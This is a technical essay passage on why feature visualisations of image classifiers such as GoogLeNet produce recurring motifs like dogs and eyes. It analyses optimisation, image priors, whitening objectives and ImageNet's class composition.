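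Runs from different starting points can also agree and still miss other images that excite the unit. For unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer 4a, an ordinary run gave something like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, with an extra term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which showed that the unit responds mainly to fur and that the eyes were one of several ways to excite it. A motif could therefore recur across a layer because it is easy for the optimisation to reach, even if few of the units depend on it. However, Olah and colleagues warn that the extra term can itself add unrelated details, such as eyes.

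### A few patterns that move the whole layer

Different units may also have similar gradients because the layer as a whole is much more sensitive to some input patterns than to others. The Jacobian, J, describes this sensitivity in a table whose row i is unit i's gradient, with one column per pixel.

Any such table has a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple parts:

J = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

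Each vₖ is a pattern of pixels, scaled to length 1 and perpendicular to the other patterns. The number sₖ, the singular value, gives the strength with which that pattern moves the layer, and the largest comes first. The list uₖ, also of length 1, gives each unit's share in the movement. Its entry for unit i, written uₖ[i], is the unit's loading on pattern k. Reading off row i gives the unit's gradient:

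gᵢ = s₁u₁[i]v₁ + s₂u₂[i]v₂ + …

The singular values multiply the loadings, so a pattern with a large s can dominate the gradients of units that have little else in common. Suppose two patterns have s = (10, 1), and two units have loadings (0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, −0.5). The cosine between the loadings is (0.09 − 0.25) / 0.34, or about −0.47, so they point in partly opposite directions. The units' gradients are (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5) in terms of v₁ and v₂. The cosine between the gradients is (9 − 0.25) / (9 + 0.25), or about 0.95, so the first step of gradient ascent changes both images in almost the same way.

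These numbers are illustrative and assume that both units load positively on the first pattern. If one unit's loading were −0.3, its gradient would point towards −v₁, which is the same pattern with light and dark exchanged. A layer with mixed signs on u₁ would form two groups of images, and units with loadings near zero would belong to neither. One motif can cover most of a layer only if most of the loadings on u₁ have the same sign and are reasonably large.

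The calculation also covers only the first few steps, because J depends on the image. As the image changes, ReLUs switch on and off, which changes the patterns and their strengths. Two runs that begin along v₁ may separate later, once the small difference along v₂ has grown enough to activate different ReLUs.

If J were the same at every image, the layer would be linear, and the best image of a given length for each unit would be its gradient, rescaled. Two units whose gradients had a cosine of 0.95 would therefore have best images with a cosine of 0.95. This similarity would not be optimisation collapse, because the optimisation would have correctly found that both units respond mostly to v₁. A dominant pattern causes collapse only if it dominates near the starting noise and other patterns replace it near better images, so it matters which images are used to measure J.

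Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, stacked the Jacobians of one layer for 64 photographs and looked for the single pattern that changes the layer's activations most across all of them, with a limit on the change to any one pixel. They then added this pattern to 50,000 other photographs, changing no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. With the pattern from the most effective layer in each network, the predicted class changed for 52 per cent of the photographs in VGG-16, 60 per cent in VGG-19 and 44 per cent in ResNet50.

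The pattern from VGG-19 also changed 60 per cent of VGG-16's predictions and 47 per cent of ResNet50's, more than those networks' own patterns did. In one layer of VGG-19, 16 photographs were enough to find a pattern that changed 56 per cent of predictions. The same pattern can therefore disturb a layer's response to very different photographs, even in different networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that some of their patterns closely resembled published feature visualisations.

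The patterns resembled images from GoogLeNet's first convolutional layer, which detects edges, and patterns from layers near the input generally changed more predictions than those from deep layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets report only the largest singular value for each layer, but the effect on the gradients depends on how far that value exceeds the second and on the signs of the loadings. Because they worked with photographs, their results cannot show whether one pattern dominates on noise, where most optimisation runs begin. The results make a common direction in the gradients plausible, but they don't show that it produces similar feature images.

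Bladon and Bent chose their objective for a related reason. TRIBE v2's predictions for nearby regions rise and fall together, and they say that simply maximising one region tends to excite many others.

### Preconditioning: the same peaks by another route

Nearly all the published GoogLeNet images come from an optimiser that does not follow the plain gradient. Olah and colleagues adjusted the strengths of the scaled waves that make up the picture, known as its Fourier basis, instead of the pixels themselves. This is a form of preconditioning, which changes the direction of each step without changing the objective. Write the image as x = Az, where z is the list of wave strengths and A turns them into pixels. One step of gradient ascent on z changes the image by

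ε · AAᵀg

instead of ε · g, where g is the ordinary gradient with respect to the pixels. At a peak, g is zero and so is AAᵀg. As long as A is invertible, the reverse also holds, so the peaks stay exactly where they were. But the route changes, and a run that would have climbed one peak may now climb another.

The same matrix AAᵀ applies to every unit, so it can raise or lower the similarity between their steps. In the worked example, suppose v₁ is a fine texture and preconditioning shrinks it tenfold. The steps become (0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, −0.5), and their cosine falls from 0.95 to −0.47. If v₁ is a coarse blob and v₂ is the fine texture, shrinking v₂ tenfold raises the cosine to 0.999. Preconditioning in the Fourier basis should therefore reduce shared speckle but might strengthen a shared coarse shape.

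Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their preconditioner only speeds up the optimisation or also leads it to different maxima. As evidence that it only adds speed, they note that the activation keeps rising as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the optimisation has not converged and is just moving very slowly. As evidence that it changes the result, the preconditioner seems to reduce fine patterns even with every other constraint switched off. Either way, the familiar images after 2,560 steps come from unfinished optimisation, so similarity between two of them does not show that their maxima are similar.

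The guarantee about the peaks fails if the change of variables discards part of the image. Bladon and Bent optimised waves on a 64 by 64 grid and set the higher frequencies of the 256 by 256 image to zero. More steps could not produce the finest detail, so their grid acts as an image prior as well as a preconditioner. Whitening, which rescales the layer's activation space instead of the image, can change the objective and therefore its peaks.

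### Where the case for collapse runs out

Repeating the runs with new random seeds would remove any similarity caused by sharing one starting image, but a motif that persists could still be an artefact of the other mechanisms. The pooling layers stay the same, and two samples of random noise have such similar statistics that the network's Jacobian may have much the same dominant pattern on both.

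Harder tests change the path each run takes, by using a different preconditioner, a softened backward pass like that of Satkiewicz and colleagues, or varied photographs instead of noise as starting points. If the motif survives these changes, and longer runs find no image that activates the units more strongly, optimisation collapse can explain little of it. The motif would then have to come from something all the runs still share, such as the objective, the image prior or the units themselves.

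GoogLeNet is evidence against the general claim that optimisation gives different units the same image. Olah and colleagues used essentially the same optimiser for every channel, with pooling, ReLUs and unfinished runs, yet the images from layers 4a to 5a are varied. If different units do get the same image elsewhere, something about that particular network or layer must make the effect worse.

The explanation also fits the clearest reported case poorly, because He and Pugeault's backward projection involved no optimisation that could have stopped in the wrong place. The Jacobian argument might still apply, since a fixed backward projection can also have a few dominant patterns. But the central spot appeared only after the extra training, so if the argument does apply, the training would have made one pattern dominant, and the similarity would be a property of the trained weights.

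## How much of the likeness comes from the objective and the image prior?

Even a perfect search could return similar images for different units, because the objective a(x) and the image prior R(x) determine which image is best. If both favour the same kind of image for many units, longer runs and new random starts will not make the results more distinct. No one seems to have measured how much of the likeness in a deep layer arises this way. But a small calculation shows how large the effect could be, and several newer methods that change the objective or the prior provide some indirect evidence.

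### A direction that many units share

Suppose that two units each compute a weighted sum of activations in the layer below. Both put a weight of 0.9 on the activation c along a common direction, and 0.44 on an activation along a direction of their own, p or q:

unit 1 = 0.9c + 0.44p

unit 2 = 0.9c + 0.44q

Each list of weights has a length of about 1, and the cosine between the two lists is about 0.9², or 0.81. Suppose also that c has a variance of 100 across ordinary photographs, while p and q each have a variance of 9. Then c typically changes by about 10 from one photograph to another, and p and q by about 3.

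An image can't raise these activations without limit. A simple assumption is that each image has a fixed budget, and that a change of one standard deviation costs the same in every direction:

c²/100 + p²/9 + q²/9 = 1

Under this budget, the best value of each activation is proportional to its weight times its variance. For unit 1, that gives 0.9 × 100 = 90 for c and 0.44 × 9 = 3.96 for p. The best activation vectors (c, p, q) therefore point along (90, 3.96, 0) for unit 1 and (90, 0, 3.96) for unit 2. Their cosine similarity is 90² / (90² + 3.96²), or 0.998, so they are almost identical. Both vectors are optimal for their units, so the similarity isn't caused by optimisation collapse.

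Whitening removes the advantage of the common direction. One way to whiten is to divide each weight, before the run, by the variance of its activation. The variances then cancel, and the best vectors point along (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.44), with a cosine of 0.81. The remaining likeness comes from the overlap in the weights.

The result is different for two channels of the layer in which the common direction lies, because each channel is a separate axis of that layer's activation space and the channels' own directions have a cosine of 0. Any likeness must come from the way the channels vary together. Suppose 512 channels contribute equally to one common direction, and every other direction has the same, smaller variance. The best activation vectors for two channels then have a cosine of 0.22 if the common direction has 12 times the variance of the others, and 0.95 if it has 101 times.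 Whitening would reduce the cosine to 0. In a wide layer, a single common direction therefore needs far more variance than any other before it can make all the images alike.

These figures compare activation vectors, not pictures. Two pictures with almost the same activations can still differ in any detail that the layer discards.

### Cosine objectives and whitening

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues used an objective that depends more on direction than the usual one. With h for the activation vector at one position and v for the chosen direction, they maximised

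(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This is the dot product of h and v multiplied by the nth power of their cosine. An image that raises activations in other directions makes h longer without bringing it closer to v, so the cosine and the score fall. Carter and colleagues also found that whitening the activation space can improve the images, but added, "We don't yet fully understand this phenomenon."

One possible explanation for the likeness is a common direction with very large variance. For the example of units 1 and 2, the table gives the cosine between the two units' best activation vectors under four objectives. Objectives that include a cosine use n = 4.

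| Objective | Cosine between the best vectors |
|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.998 |
| Dot product × cosine⁴ | 0.97 |
| Whitened dot product | 0.81 |
| Whitened dot product × cosine⁴ | 0.05 |

The cosine factor alone makes little difference here, because most of each unit's weight already lies along the common direction. Whitening alone lowers the likeness to the level of overlap in the weights. Together they make the best vectors almost perpendicular, although the weights have a cosine of 0.81. This happens because the cosine factor then measures the angle to the rescaled weights, which depend mostly on p or q. Images from the combined objective could therefore fail to show a real overlap between units.

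*Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook that reproduces the atlas with the open-source library Lucid, computes the whitening matrix from the average products of activations without first subtracting their means. A high average activation across many channels therefore also counts as a common direction.

The notebook's cosine factor may have less effect than the formula suggests. The code averages over the 512 channels instead of summing as a true cosine would, does not divide by the length of v, and raises any result below 0.1 to 0.1. Below that threshold the factor is constant, so only the whitened dot product affects the optimisation. Whether this happens depends on the scale of the activations. If it does, some of the benefit people attribute to the cosine might come from whitening.

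Whitening also changes the objective for a single channel, making it proportional to the part of the channel's activation that can't be linearly predicted from all the other channels. If two channels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, for example, whitening replaces the first channel's activation h₁ with a multiple of h₁ − 0.9h₂. The best image then has to activate the first channel while keeping the second channel's activation low. The two channels' images would therefore look different even if both channels responded to nearly the same photographs. If a recurring pattern disappears after whitening, the common direction was responsible for it, but the units may still respond to that pattern.

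The worked example also assumes that variation across photographs determines which activations an image can produce. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, found that this assumption does not always hold. They used the cosine objective with n = 4 to push pairs of units in GoogLeNet towards 60 different combinations of activations, with five random seeds for each pair. For comparison, they measured the same units' responses to ImageNet photographs.

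Two of the pairs had no correlation across the photographs but behaved differently under optimisation. In one, raising either unit's activation lowered the other's in proportion. In the other, a single image could excite both units almost as much as their separate feature images did. For the second pair, the usual objective doesn't favour an image that excites only one unit over one that excites both. Hamblin and colleagues chose pairs with extreme or near-zero correlations, so their examples don't show how common this is in a layer.

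### Penalties and random transformations

The image prior can also make images alike. Zhou and colleagues point out that maximising s(x) − λR(x), where s(x) is the unit's activation, is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(s(x) − λR(x))

The penalty therefore acts as an implicit assumption about what images look like, usually the same one for every unit.

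Smoothness penalties are the simplest case, though some programs blur the image at each step instead. Suppose that two units' gradients stay constant during the run and that each has a coarse and a fine component, (1, 1) for one unit and (1, −1) for the other. With a quadratic penalty that treats both components equally, the best images have a cosine similarity of 0. If the penalty weights fine detail ten times as heavily, the best images become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.98 because the penalty has removed most of the difference between them. As with preconditioning, the penalty makes the images less alike if the units share fine speckle and differ in their coarse shapes.

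In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note that smoothness penalties and blurring also suppress genuine features such as edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces this problem.

Random transformations favour patterns that still excite the unit after a shift, a rotation or a change of scale. Rotation leaves a round spot unchanged but may stop a thin line from matching the filter, so strong rotations could make round shapes more common in every unit's image. The atlas notebook rotates images by up to 20 degrees and shrinks them to as little as two-thirds of their size, much more than the 5 degrees and 5 per cent in the GoogLeNet example from *Feature Visualization*.

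According to Fel and colleagues, researchers generally need more and stronger transformations for deeper models. A comparison between a shallow network and a deep one may therefore also compare a weak prior with a strong one. Using the same settings for every layer avoids this problem within a single network.

### MACO: fixed strengths, free positions

Fel and colleagues developed MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation) because the usual method gave poor images for large modern networks. They used the usual Fourier method to make images for the class outputs of a vision transformer, then averaged the strength of the spatial frequencies in them. The images had far more fine detail than photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG. An excess of fine detail in every image could make images from a modern network look alike, whatever the units respond to.

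A Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks and troughs fall. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their averages over a large set of natural photographs and optimises only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. In the main experiments, each run has 256 steps. At each step, the program adds a little noise to the image and evaluates a random crop, which covers about a quarter of the image on average.

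Every MACO image starts with the same balance of coarse and fine detail, so the images may share a general texture. Their contents can still differ a great deal, because the phases determine where edges and shapes appear. If r_k is the magnitude of wave k, and φ_k and ψ_k are its phases in two images, the cosine between the images' pixels is

Σ r_k² cos(φ_k − ψ_k) / Σ r_k²

Leaving aside the images' average brightness, the cosine is close to 0 when the phases are unrelated, because the terms tend to cancel. In photographs the coarsest waves are by far the strongest, so a few of them largely determine the cosine. Two MACO images with the same broad layout will have a high cosine even if their details differ.

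Random crops might produce a central subject. If the crops stay inside the picture, they include the middle more often than the corners, so the optimiser updates the middle more. MACO's optional transparency mask, which hides areas that the gradients changed little, could also make a central subject stand out in every image.

The reported results suggest that images for different classes can still be told apart even though their magnitudes are fixed. Fel and colleagues made 500 class images for each of three networks and tested them on six other classifiers. For ResNetV2, the other classifiers assigned 82 to 97 per cent of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 20 to 64 per cent of the images from the Fourier method. In a separate test, 174 participants predicted which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would excite a class output more. Those who saw MACO images did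 better than those who saw Fourier images, who did not do significantly better than participants who saw no feature images.

Fel and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time for FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and recorded the class logit the optimiser reached.

| Wave magnitudes | Random transformations | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Crops and noise | 5.05 |
| Fixed | Noise only | 8.18 |
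| Fixed | None | 11.7 |
| Free | Usual set | 3.22 |
| Free | None | 12.4 |

Without transformations, fixing the magnitudes lowers the logit by only about 6 per cent. Random transformations lower it by more than half when the magnitudes are fixed, and by about three-quarters when they are free. The familiar image therefore activates the output far less than the strongest possible image does, mostly because of the transformations. The images that activated the output most also scored worst on both of Fel and colleagues' measures of realism. Fel and colleagues tested only class outputs and did not compare the images of different units.

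### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, criticise existing methods for producing "repetitive patterns", meaning motifs that repeat within a single image, such as a dog's face appearing many times. They don't claim that these methods produce the same image for different units, but one of their tests is relevant to that question.

VITAL changes a picture so that its activations match those of reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. The reference images are photographs of the class for a class output, and the patches that activate the unit most for a hidden unit. For each channel in a few selected layers, VITAL sorts the activations from all positions by size and reduces the differences from the sorted activations of the reference images. Sorting discards the positions, so the picture has to contain the right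 amount of each feature, but the features can be in different places. If a channel for eyes is active at only a few positions in the reference photographs, a picture full of eyes matches poorly.

For hidden units, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit. This should exclude features that merely occur alongside the target, such as grass behind a bird's beak.

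Görgün and colleagues tested the method on several networks. For ResNet50, they measured how often the network itself assigned each method's images to the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did the same.

| Images | ResNet50 (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.30 | 6.73 |
| MACO | 29.43 | 12.87 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00 | 29.90 |
| VITAL | 99.90 | 66.62 |
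| Photographs | – | 69.11 |

Almost four-fifths of the Fourier images excited some other class more than the one they were made for, so maximising one unit often fails to produce an image specific to that unit, at least for class outputs. DeepInversion also maximises the class output, but it requires the image to match the average feature statistics that the network stored during training. Those statistics are the same for every class, yet all its images were classified correctly. More specific images for these outputs therefore exist, and a shared prior doesn't prevent the optimiser from finding them.

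The most direct test of likeness between units comes from Görgün and colleagues, who plotted photographs and feature visualisations of five dog breeds in two dimensions according to their activations in ResNet50's penultimate layer. The photographs formed a separate cluster for each breed. The visualisations from the Fourier-based methods all fell on a single point far from any photograph, while those from DeepInversion and VITAL fell in the correct clusters.

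This is one of the few published results in which images for different targets collapse together. However, the plot used t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods but can distort distances, so "a single point" may exaggerate the likeness. The Fourier images may also have been grouped together because they all differ from photographs in the same way. The targets were five closely related classes, not hidden units from a deep layer.

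VITAL's success in this test is weak evidence of what the units prefer. The method uses photographs of each breed to make that breed's image, so the images should fall in the right clusters almost by construction. Using photographs could also make the images for hidden units look alike. If the top-activating photographs for many units all contain dogs, VITAL's images for those units will probably all show dogs, except where the relevance weights remove the dogs.

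The results for MACO also conflict. Other networks recognised more than 80 per cent of the ResNetV2 images in the study by Fel and colleagues, but ResNet50 recognised only 29 per cent of its own MACO images in the study by Görgün and colleagues. The studies used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes, 512 pixels wide in the first and 224 in the second. Researchers should check that a likeness persists under changes like these before attributing it to a network.

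### Generative models as priors

A generative prior is much stronger than a penalty. The program adjusts the input z of an image generator G, so every visualisation must be an image G(z) that the generator can produce. The results are realistic even for large networks, but Fel and colleagues argue that the network's contribution cannot be separated from the generator's. If the generator has learned to centre the subject against a blurred background, this layout could appear in every unit's image.

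A strong prior can also allow an objective that separates units better. Maximising a class's probability penalises images that excite other classes, but it usually gives worse-looking pictures than maximising its logit. *Feature Visualization* reports that very strong regularisation with generative models solves this problem, and describes probabilities as a principled objective then. For hidden units, which have no softmax, an objective could subtract the average activation of the other units in the layer, much as Bladon and Bent did with brain regions.

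The most explicit treatment of the prior is the method that Zhou and colleagues proposed in May 2026. They look for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Its average activation must reach a chosen level, and subject to that condition it must stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p(x). They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

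q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where a larger β means a higher average activation. No image is ruled out, but images that excite the unit become more probable.

Zhou and colleagues draw images from this distribution with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, the program predicts the finished picture, computes the gradient of the unit's activation on it, and moves the noisy picture slightly along that gradient.

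They compared this method with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which optimises the text prompt of an image generator, on 100 features from the vision model DINOv3. They adjusted all three methods to reach similar activations. Four human raters scored from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made the set. The new method averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95. The raters' descriptions of each feature also agreed slightly more for the new method, but this doesn't show whether they described different features differently.

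Because p(x) is the same for every unit, it cancels when one unit's distribution is divided by another's:

q₁(x) / q₂(x) ∝ exp(β(s₁(x) − s₂(x)))

For the same β, a perfect sampler would apply the same bias towards natural pictures to every unit, so any difference between the units' distributions would come from their activations. A real diffusion model only approximates p(x), so it may add biases of its own.

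But natural images can themselves contain a strong common direction. Suppose that c, p and q from the earlier example follow a bell curve across photographs, with an average of zero and variances of 100, 9 and 9. Multiplying that distribution by exp(βs) shifts the average activations in proportion to each weight times its variance. For the two units, the shifts are along (90, 3.96, 0) and (90, 0, 3.96), so their cosine is again 0.998. A prior that matched natural images perfectly would therefore restore the likeness that whitening removes. The likeness would then be informative, because photographs that excite either unit mostly do so through c.

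Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much additional guidance can change an image without reducing a unit's activation. They guided the sampler with both a feature's activation and CLIP's score for a fixed text prompt. Across four images, the activation stayed between about 16.1 and 17.7, while the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed greatly. If the images for every unit in a layer were generated with the same additional guidance, they could share a subject even though each strongly activated its unit. An image prior with a hidden bias towards certain subjects might have the same effect.

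Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite risk, that a prior based on natural images may hide patterns that matter to the network but would never appear in a photograph. If units differ mainly in their responses to such patterns, natural-looking images will make them seem more alike than they are.

### Robustly trained networks

Adversarially robust networks can be visualised with less of a prior. They are trained to classify images correctly even after small changes designed to mislead them. Fel and colleagues link the fine noise in unconstrained images to a network's sensitivity to such changes, and note that the noise is less common with robust networks. If a recurring pattern still appeared in a robust network's images without penalties, random transformations or a generator, these priors could not be its cause.

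The evidence so far is slight. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) reproduces earlier images made for the "dog", "bird" and "insect" outputs of a robust ResNet. The method starts with random samples from a normal distribution fitted to training photographs, then changes them by projected gradient ascent, which can keep an image within a set distance of its starting point. The results resemble the three kinds of animal, although the network was trained only to tell them apart. Distinct, recognisable images therefore don't always require a strong prior.

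Even this procedure has priors, because the starting pictures already have some of the colours and coarse structure of photographs, and a limit on distance from them would preserve part of that. Three very different classes are also an easy test, since any recurring pattern strong enough to make a dog look like an insect would be obvious.

Robust training also changes the network's weights, so if a robust network gave more varied images than an ordinary one, its units might simply have more varied features. A fairer way to estimate the prior's share would be to take one robust network and make images for the same hidden units with and without the usual penalties and transformations. The difference in the effective number of patterns would then come from the prior alone.

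## Does the training data explain the recurring dogs and eyes?

The training photographs may also cause recurring patterns. If a network learns from many pictures of dogs, dogs may appear in its feature images even when the search works perfectly and the image prior is neutral. This is the usual explanation for the dogs' faces and eyes that fill the pictures made by DeepDream, a program from 2015, and it accounts for them fairly well.

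### How DeepDream chooses its subject

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, started from an ordinary photograph, picked a layer and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had already detected. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the change makes it look more like one. The layer then responds more strongly at the next step, and eventually a detailed bird appears. Deep layers produced whole creatures, such as a "pig-snail" and a "dog-fish". Miller, in *DeepDream*, describes an early result made from a photograph of a cat, in which the animal had two pairs of eyes on its head and another pair on its haunches.

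Google's code notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, applies the method to GoogLeNet and enhances layer 4c by default. It works at four image sizes, each 1.4 times as wide as the one before, and takes ten steps of gradient ascent at each size. The same motif can therefore appear both large and small in one picture. The notebook also enlarges the finished picture slightly and feeds it back in, repeating this a hundred times. Some patterns turn up more often than others in this loop. The notebook describes this as "suggestive of basins of attraction", meaning that many different starting points lead to the same result.

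DeepDream uses the layer objective, the sum of the squared activations. With hᵢ for the activation of neuron i, and a factor of ½ to keep the gradient tidy, it is

L(x) = ½(h₁² + h₂² + …)

and its gradient is

∂L/∂x = h₁ · ∂h₁/∂x + h₂ · ∂h₂/∂x + …

Each neuron's gradient is weighted by its current activation, so a neuron with an activation of 10 has five times the weight of one with an activation of 2, and one with zero activation has no influence. The notebook describes its objective as the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Taking the square root changes only the length of the gradient, and the notebook rescales every step anyway.

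Neurons that respond to the same pattern also reinforce each other. Suppose that 15 of a layer's 256 units respond to the same dog pattern, and each of the other 241 responds to a pattern of its own. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the layer is linear, the patterns are perpendicular and equally strong, and the starting image contains the same amount of each. Because 15 units amplify the dog pattern, a step of size ε multiplies it by 1 + 15ε, but multiplies every other pattern by only 1 + ε. With ε = 0.05, the dog pattern is about 165 times as strong as any other after ten steps, and it accounts for 99 per cent of the image's squared length.

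Activation maximisation on the same layer would give 15 identical feature images and 241 unrelated ones, so the effective number of patterns would be 256² / (15² + 241), or about 141. A layer can therefore produce a DeepDream picture that contains almost only dogs, even when 94 per cent of its units have nothing to do with them.

Real layers are not linear, but GoogLeNet's published images show a similar contrast. The channel images from layer 4c include wheels and houses as well as dogs. DeepDream shows what strongly activates a layer as a whole, but it does not show that the layer's units all respond to the same thing.

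A different objective can also change the subject without any new training. To get more variety, the notebook uses a second photograph, such as one of flowers, as a guide. At each position in the picture, the program finds the guide's activations that best match the current ones and pushes the picture towards them. The choice of layer also affects what appears. *Deepdream prototypes* (2015) reports chalice-like bowls, a rarer motif, from enhancing one branch of layer 3a. GoogLeNet had evidently learned about more than animals, but the standard settings seldom produced other subjects.

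### Dogs and people in the ImageNet challenge

Mordvintsev and colleagues attributed the animals in the visualisations to the network being "trained mostly on images of animals". GoogLeNet learned from the ImageNet challenge set, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The set has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 images per class. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether programs could tell very similar classes apart. The set now has 120 dog breeds, which make up 12 per cent of its classes.

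Dogs make up between 10.7 and 12.2 per cent of the training images, nearly the same as their share of the classes. No class has more than 1,300 training images, so the 880 other classes leave at least 137,167 images for the dogs, and the 120 dog classes can have at most 156,000. In the validation set, which has 50 images per class, dogs make up exactly 12 per cent.

Other counts of the dog classes range from 118, in Miller's account, to 126 in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) and 130 in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020). They probably differ in whether they include wild relatives such as the dingo. The count of 130 comes from a division of all 1,000 classes into 11 groups:

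| Group | Classes |
|---|---|
| Devices | 172 |
| Dogs | 130 |
| Implements, containers and miscellaneous objects | 117 |
| Clothes and coverings | 92 |
| Structures and furnishings | 90 |
| Other mammals | 88 |
| Vehicles | 68 |
| Food, plants and fungi | 63 |
| Invertebrates | 61 |
| Reptiles, fish and amphibians | 60 |
| Birds | 59 |

Animals account for 398 classes, or about 40 per cent, so it is an exaggeration to say that the dataset is mostly animals. It has more classes of devices than of dogs, but DeepDream is not known for producing devices. The number of classes in a group therefore can't fully explain what recurs in the images.

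The figures for people are stronger evidence that the content of the photographs alone does not determine the motifs. Only three classes depict people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But people also appear in photographs of other things, and Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) found at least one human face in 17 per cent of the images in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*. More photographs contain a human face than a dog, although the faces may often be small. Yet people are rare in DeepDream's pictures, according to the computer graphics researcher Aaron Hertzmann in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*.

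The labels probably explain the recurring dogs. Training rewards a network for telling a whippet from a greyhound but hardly ever requires it to tell one kind of person from another. Yang and colleagues also trained networks on images after blurring or covering every face they found, and accuracy fell by no more than 1 per cent, so human faces evidently contribute little to the task.

People can still appear in a visualisation if they are often photographed with the labelled object. Mordvintsev and colleagues made images for the "dumbbell" output of one network and found a muscular arm attached to the dumbbells. They suggest that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm. Yang and colleagues found faces in 59 per cent of clothing photographs but in fewer than 2 per cent of bird photographs. The clothing figure suggests another explanation for the faces in Linse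 and colleagues' image for "poncho", since many training photographs of ponchos probably show the wearer's face. However, those faces looked like animals' faces, which fits this explanation less well.

Some of the recurring eyes might also come from human faces in the training images. Yang and colleagues trained networks on images with blurred faces. If human faces are an important source, feature visualisations from those networks should contain fewer eyes, but no one seems to have published that comparison.

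### Networks trained on places and cars

The best evidence for the data explanation comes from training the same kind of network on different photographs. Mordvintsev and colleagues also ran DeepDream on a GoogLeNet trained on Places, an MIT collection of photographs labelled by type of scene. They started from random noise, so the subjects could not have come from the starting image. The pictures filled with architectural forms instead of dogs. Hertzmann shows more pictures from networks trained on places and on cars, which also lack the familiar dogs. Mike Tyka, one of DeepDream's creators, wrote in *Deepdream/Inceptionism* (2015) that training on new datasets was "really the way to get more out of DeepDream".

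These comparisons depend on looking at pictures, but a study of individual units found the same pattern. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) compared a network trained on ImageNet with one trained on Places. It used 8,220 photographs of scenes, with every object labelled, to identify what the units in the last pooling layer detected. In the ImageNet network, 15 of the 256 units detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs, such as legs. In the Places network, 15 units detected buildings.

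The ImageNet figure is the basis for the 15 dog units in the worked example. It suggests that dog units are a minority of the layer, although photographs of scenes may contain too few animals to reveal all of them. A unit that counts as a dog detector may also respond strongly to many other things. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examined three units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that an earlier study had matched most closely with buses. On average, bus photographs activated these units more than other photographs did, but none of the units met the earlier study's standard, which requires at least 75 per cent of a unit's strongest responses to be to the named object.

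The training data may affect the number of distinct patterns as well as their subject. *Network Dissection* (2017) compared each unit's active areas with labelled regions of photographs, then counted how many different concepts had at least one matching unit. Networks trained on Places matched more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, possibly because scenes require more varied features. This is weak evidence that ImageNet networks have less variety, because a unit can match only a concept that someone has labelled, and several units for different shapes of dog's ear might all count as "dog" or as nothing.

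The central spot in He and Pugeault's saliency network, which appeared only after further training, also fits the pattern. But that training introduced both new photographs and a new task, so the change could be due to either.

This evidence shows that the content of the patterns depends on the training data, but it doesn't explain why so few patterns appear. Training on buildings instead of dogs changes the motif, but the new pictures can be just as repetitive. A dataset with 1,000 classes could in principle give a network hundreds of equally prominent motifs.

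### Parts that many classes share

Hertzmann suggests that animals may recur more than other subjects because they share visible parts. All birds have eyes and beaks, for example, whereas a soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella have little in common visually. He does not test this explanation.

The suggestion is plausible given how training works. Layer 4c of GoogLeNet has 512 channels for 1,000 classes, too few for each class to have its own. A channel that detects eyes can help to recognise most of the 398 animal classes, while one that detects saxophone keys helps with very few. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors across the whole dataset, so it should favour parts that many classes share. This would also explain why devices recur less than dogs although they have more classes. Vehicles share wheels, and GoogLeNet does have many wheel detectors in 4c, which fits this explanation.

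If Hertzmann is right, the repetition should be strongest in the layers that represent parts and weaker in the deepest layers, where units can specialise in whole objects. Qin and colleagues' cluster sizes peak in the middle of VGG-16, which is weak evidence for this.

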